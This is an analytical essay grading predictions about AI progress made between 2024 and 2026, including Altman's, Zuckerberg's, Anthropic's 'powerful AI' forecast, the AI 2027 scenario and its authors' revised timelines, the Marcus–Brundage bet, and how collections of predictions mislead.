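A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, argued that none of this had happened. Coding agents had become very capable, and companies assumed that the skill would carry over to other office work, but no equivalent of Claude Code appeared for other jobs. ChatGPT Agent, one of the products released, spent 14 minutes trying unsuccessfully to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

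Newport is right about work outside programming, where the best agent of October 2025 could do only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Altman's prediction did better within programming. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) score their own forecasts, cites Claude Code as bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025. Companies were clearly paying for agents, but sales don't show that output changed, and METR's trials found no reliable speedup that year. Altman also wrote only that this "may" happen, so the prediction, read strictly, could not turn out false.

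Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan the same month that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer". Mid-level engineers get assignments lasting days and finish most of them without correction. At the end of 2025, the best agent METR had measured failed about half of five-hour tasks, so the prediction was wrong unless he meant only that AI could write code of that quality.

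Zuckerberg also guessed in 2025, in a remark quoted by jessicata, that "in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on its own coding agents, not counting autocomplete. That period has now ended. Meta does not seem to have published the share, but the prediction has plausibly come true, since AI was probably writing over 90% of Anthropic's merged code by mid-2026.

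### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic made the boldest official forecast of any AI company. In March 2025 it sent the White House recommendations on AI policy, and its blog post summarizing them says "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the submission itself says only that such systems "could emerge" that soon. "Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%. The blog post attributes the forecast to an essay by Dario Amodei, which is even more cautious and allows that powerful AI might take much longer.

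Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult programs from scratch. It would use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and work by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. A company could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

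Redwood Research made this prediction testable. It reasoned that such a system could take over AI research, most remote scientific work and most remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. For earlier milestones, Redwood Research compressed the schedule in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. The table compares these milestones with the evidence so far.

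| Date | What the schedule requires | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and agents complete most one-day tasks | Close. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, or perhaps 6 hours on a company's own work |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and agents complete most two-week tasks | Probably missed on task length |
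| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast, and agents complete most tasks of many months | Missed on task length. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided |
| December 2026 | Agents fully automate research engineering | Not reached, by METR's account of Anthropic |
| February 2027 | Agents fully automate AI research | Open |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | Open |

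The six-hour figure in the first row comes from Redwood Research's guess that agents' time horizons are half as long on a company's own engineering tasks as on METR's tasks.

Speedups are harder to judge. In October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them 12 times faster. That was well above the September milestone, but METR gave these polls little weight.

Redwood Research gave the whole prediction about a 6% chance. It forecast that in December 2026 AI would make engineers about 1.75 times as fast and typically complete tasks nearly a day long. That forecast now looks too cautious. Redwood had calculated that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only 70%, and METR's assessment of Anthropic implies that AI has already sped up progress there by about that much.

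The prediction is still open, but it will probably fail as a whole. AI has impressively met the requirement to prove unsolved theorems. It has done nothing comparable with novels or in taking over most office jobs, and agents would have to improve enormously in seven months for the whole prediction to come true.

### *AI 2027* and the grading of its first year

In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the forecast "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, which it published in April 2025 as *AI 2027*. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it fully automates coding in early 2027 and builds AI far smarter than people by the end of the year.

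The scenario's description of agents in 2025 was restrained. In it, companies advertise assistants that can order a burrito, but these "struggle to get widespread usage". Coding agents make substantial changes on their own and sometimes save days of work, but agents in general are "in practice unreliable". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment from February 2026, judges nearly all of this correct, and the description fits the other evidence from 2025 better than Altman's prediction does. The scenario was wrong about the competition. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real leader was at most about two months ahead.

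Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, across the scenario's numerical predictions, reality was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. Under the scenario, for example, the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

The overall score depends on some debatable choices. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the speed in a typical run of the authors' model, but at 66% of the speed in their published graph, which contained an error. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75% instead of 65%, because seven were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

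The score for how much AI speeds up software research was only 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors said this was mostly because the AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate for early 2025, the starting point. The scenario was written before METR published its trial showing a slowdown. Progress during 2025 was therefore faster than 17% suggests. By August 2026, with more data, the authors put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

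### Why the authors kept changing their dates

The story in *AI 2027* was not the median forecast of any of its authors, as titotal notes in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, though many readers took the title to mean that they expected AGI in 2027. They chose 2027 as roughly the most likely single year. Their medians were later because they allowed for the possibility that AGI might take decades. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that newspapers compared the old most likely year with new medians, which made the delay look bigger than it was.

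The table shows how the two main authors' median forecasts for AGI changed. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in their model and METR's slowdown trial. Kokotajlo: a discussion with Greenblatt |
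| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model that expected less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Estimates of coding speedups and company revenue |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

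The change in April was partly a matter of judgment. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. If horizons double every four months, as he now estimated, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

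In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Let u be the current speedup, so that u = 2 means programmers work twice as fast. The method assumes that u − 1, the extra speed, doubles every D months. If a speedup of U is the point at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, it will reach that point in

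D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months

The forecast date depends heavily on the speedup u, which nobody has measured well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's estimates as u = 2, U = 20 and a doubling time D of 5 months, which put the date 21 months away, in the spring of 2028. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggested u = 4 and a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to nine months. Kokotajlo took a lower bound of u = 1.04 from METR's second trial, and at his doubling time that value would lengthen the wait to almost four years.

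METR's assessment of Anthropic then provided better evidence, at least for one company. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. On this measure, actual progress had moved five months ahead of the scenario. The new evidence also reversed an earlier change to the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

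Most of Lifland and colleagues' new methods give 2027 as the date for AI that can replace the best human researchers, though one based on employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development and relies on METR's uncertain estimate of Anthropic's pace. They deserve credit for moving their dates in both directions and giving reasons. But within two years, Kokotajlo's median moved about three years later and then back again, so any one of these dates is a poor basis for a plan.

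Others reacted to METR's assessment too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain skeptical.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had also predicted AGI by 2027, in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected that fitting AI into ordinary work would be tedious at first, and that companies would later be able to use agents like new remote colleagues. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) found that agents' use of tools was on track in March 2026 but that this "drop-in coworker" did not exist yet; the deadline is still a year away. Claude did most of that analysis, so it is more a convenient summary than an independent judgment.

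### The tasks in the Marcus and Brundage bet

Critics have also made predictions with deadlines. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting that language models will lead to AGI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they bet on. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a better than 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to come out ahead on average. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* initially gave Brundage a 17% chance.

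A panel of judges will decide the bet, so the verdicts below are provisional.

| Task for an AI system | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Probably met |
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Unclear |
| Write short biographies without made-up facts | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Unclear |
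| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | Not met as worded |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Very probably met |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | No known case |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | No known case |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Arguable for mathematics |

The task about proofs once looked hard, but in "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (October 2026) Axiom Math announced that AI agents had formalized a proof of about 15,000 pages. Brundage can lose only two of the ten tasks, so even if AI masters all the others, it must also produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery for him to win. This year's results in mathematics make a discovery the most likely of the three, if the judges accept mathematics as science.

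Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. jessicata graded this correct and thought AI could perhaps do only the reading task. A commenter replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the programming task too, since 10,000 lines is not much in some languages. Marcus would still be right if AI could do two of the ten tasks, but the dispute matters for the bet.

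The task requires the AI to work from a description in ordinary language or from conversations with a non-expert, and joining together existing code libraries doesn't count. People also find it hard to write bug-free code. The agents that translated Bun introduced 19 known bugs in about a million lines, or about one in every 50,000. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have about an 83% chance of containing none. But those agents had an old program to copy and more than a million checks, neither of which the bet allows. Claude Fable 5.2 builds much smaller apps from written requests and still fails about one test in six.

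### Lunt's prediction about software projects

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) replies directly to *AI 2027*. One of its predictions for the end of 2027 is that "AI will not substantially speed up software development projects". Lunt, a programmer, disagreed, for example, with the scenario's prediction that by July 2027 someone would be able to make a game of 2025 quality in a single month. Lunt also expected AI to still be adding less than 25% to Lunt's own productivity, and thought people who rated it more highly were mistaken.

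Lunt expected language models to level off without making important breakthroughs, except by accident. The forecast rested on a distinction between shallow thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step calculation, and deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind finds useful new connections. A language model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it writes, 96 in the case of GPT-3, and cannot go back. Writing out its reasoning lets it take more steps, but Lunt compares this to a person who forgets everything about a problem every ten seconds except what they have written down.

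The theory has done badly, because AI has now produced several proofs of famous open problems, and these are about as clear a case of deep thinking as there is. The prediction about software has held up better. It is already false for some projects, such as the translation of Bun, which took 11 days instead of about a year. But METR's second trial found average time savings of only 4% to 18%, and developers with every kind of AI tool released just 30% more software. If "substantially" refers to the typical project, the question is still open.

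Lunt also criticized the method behind *AI 2027*. Its forecast of how quickly AI would improve after automating coding combined several guesses, such as how many years people would need to reach the next step without AI, and careful arithmetic can't make the result more accurate than those guesses. METR's assessment has since replaced one guess with a measurement, though only for one company.

### How collections of predictions mislead

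Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, graded 11 predictions about 2025. Eight overestimated AI, one was partly right, Marcus's was correct, and one of Taylor's own underestimated AI. Taylor had doubted that AI would be able to solve puzzles such as writing a 20-word sequence with particular repetitions, but later models did. Taylor warns that people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable predictions, so these grades don't show that people generally overestimate AI.

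Suppose that 20 out of 100 commentators expect dramatic progress next year and 80 expect little. Ten of the first group post a prediction, but only 4 of the second group do. Someone who collects the predictions finds 14, of which 10 are dramatic. If little happens, 71% of the collected predictions are wrong, even though 80% of the commentators are right.

The same collection can look accurate in a year of rapid progress. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year. His prediction came true at most several months late, though it must have seemed like typical hype when he made it.

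Bold predictions can also be hard to grade. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" in 2025. Taylor marked this mostly false but noted that the comparison is difficult because AI is far better at some things than others. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, promised agents that act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026, but nobody could observe an infinite time horizon. Even careful wording may not make a prediction easy to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* discusses a prediction about AI and top mathematics journals that its author decided over the summer had clearly failed, then found more ambiguous on a closer look.

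People who collect predictions also make mistakes. Taylor first attached the year 2035 to a prediction about the decade after AI transforms the economy, whenever that happens, and replaced it when a commenter objected.

Most of these forecasters have something to gain. Altman was about to sell agents, and Anthropic made its forecast while advising the government on AI policy. Marcus has a reputation as a skeptic to protect. The AI Futures Project wants AI companies to pause, and short timelines make a pause seem more urgent. These interests don't make a forecast wrong, and company leaders also know about unreleased models. But the interests are a reason to give more weight to people who write down what would prove them wrong, as Marcus and Brundage did, or who publish their own errors, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did.

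One commenter on Taylor's review suggested having a program gather every checkable prediction by about 100 prominent people and score them all. That would stop collectors from picking only the most striking claims, but it would still miss people who expected an ordinary year and saw no reason to say so.
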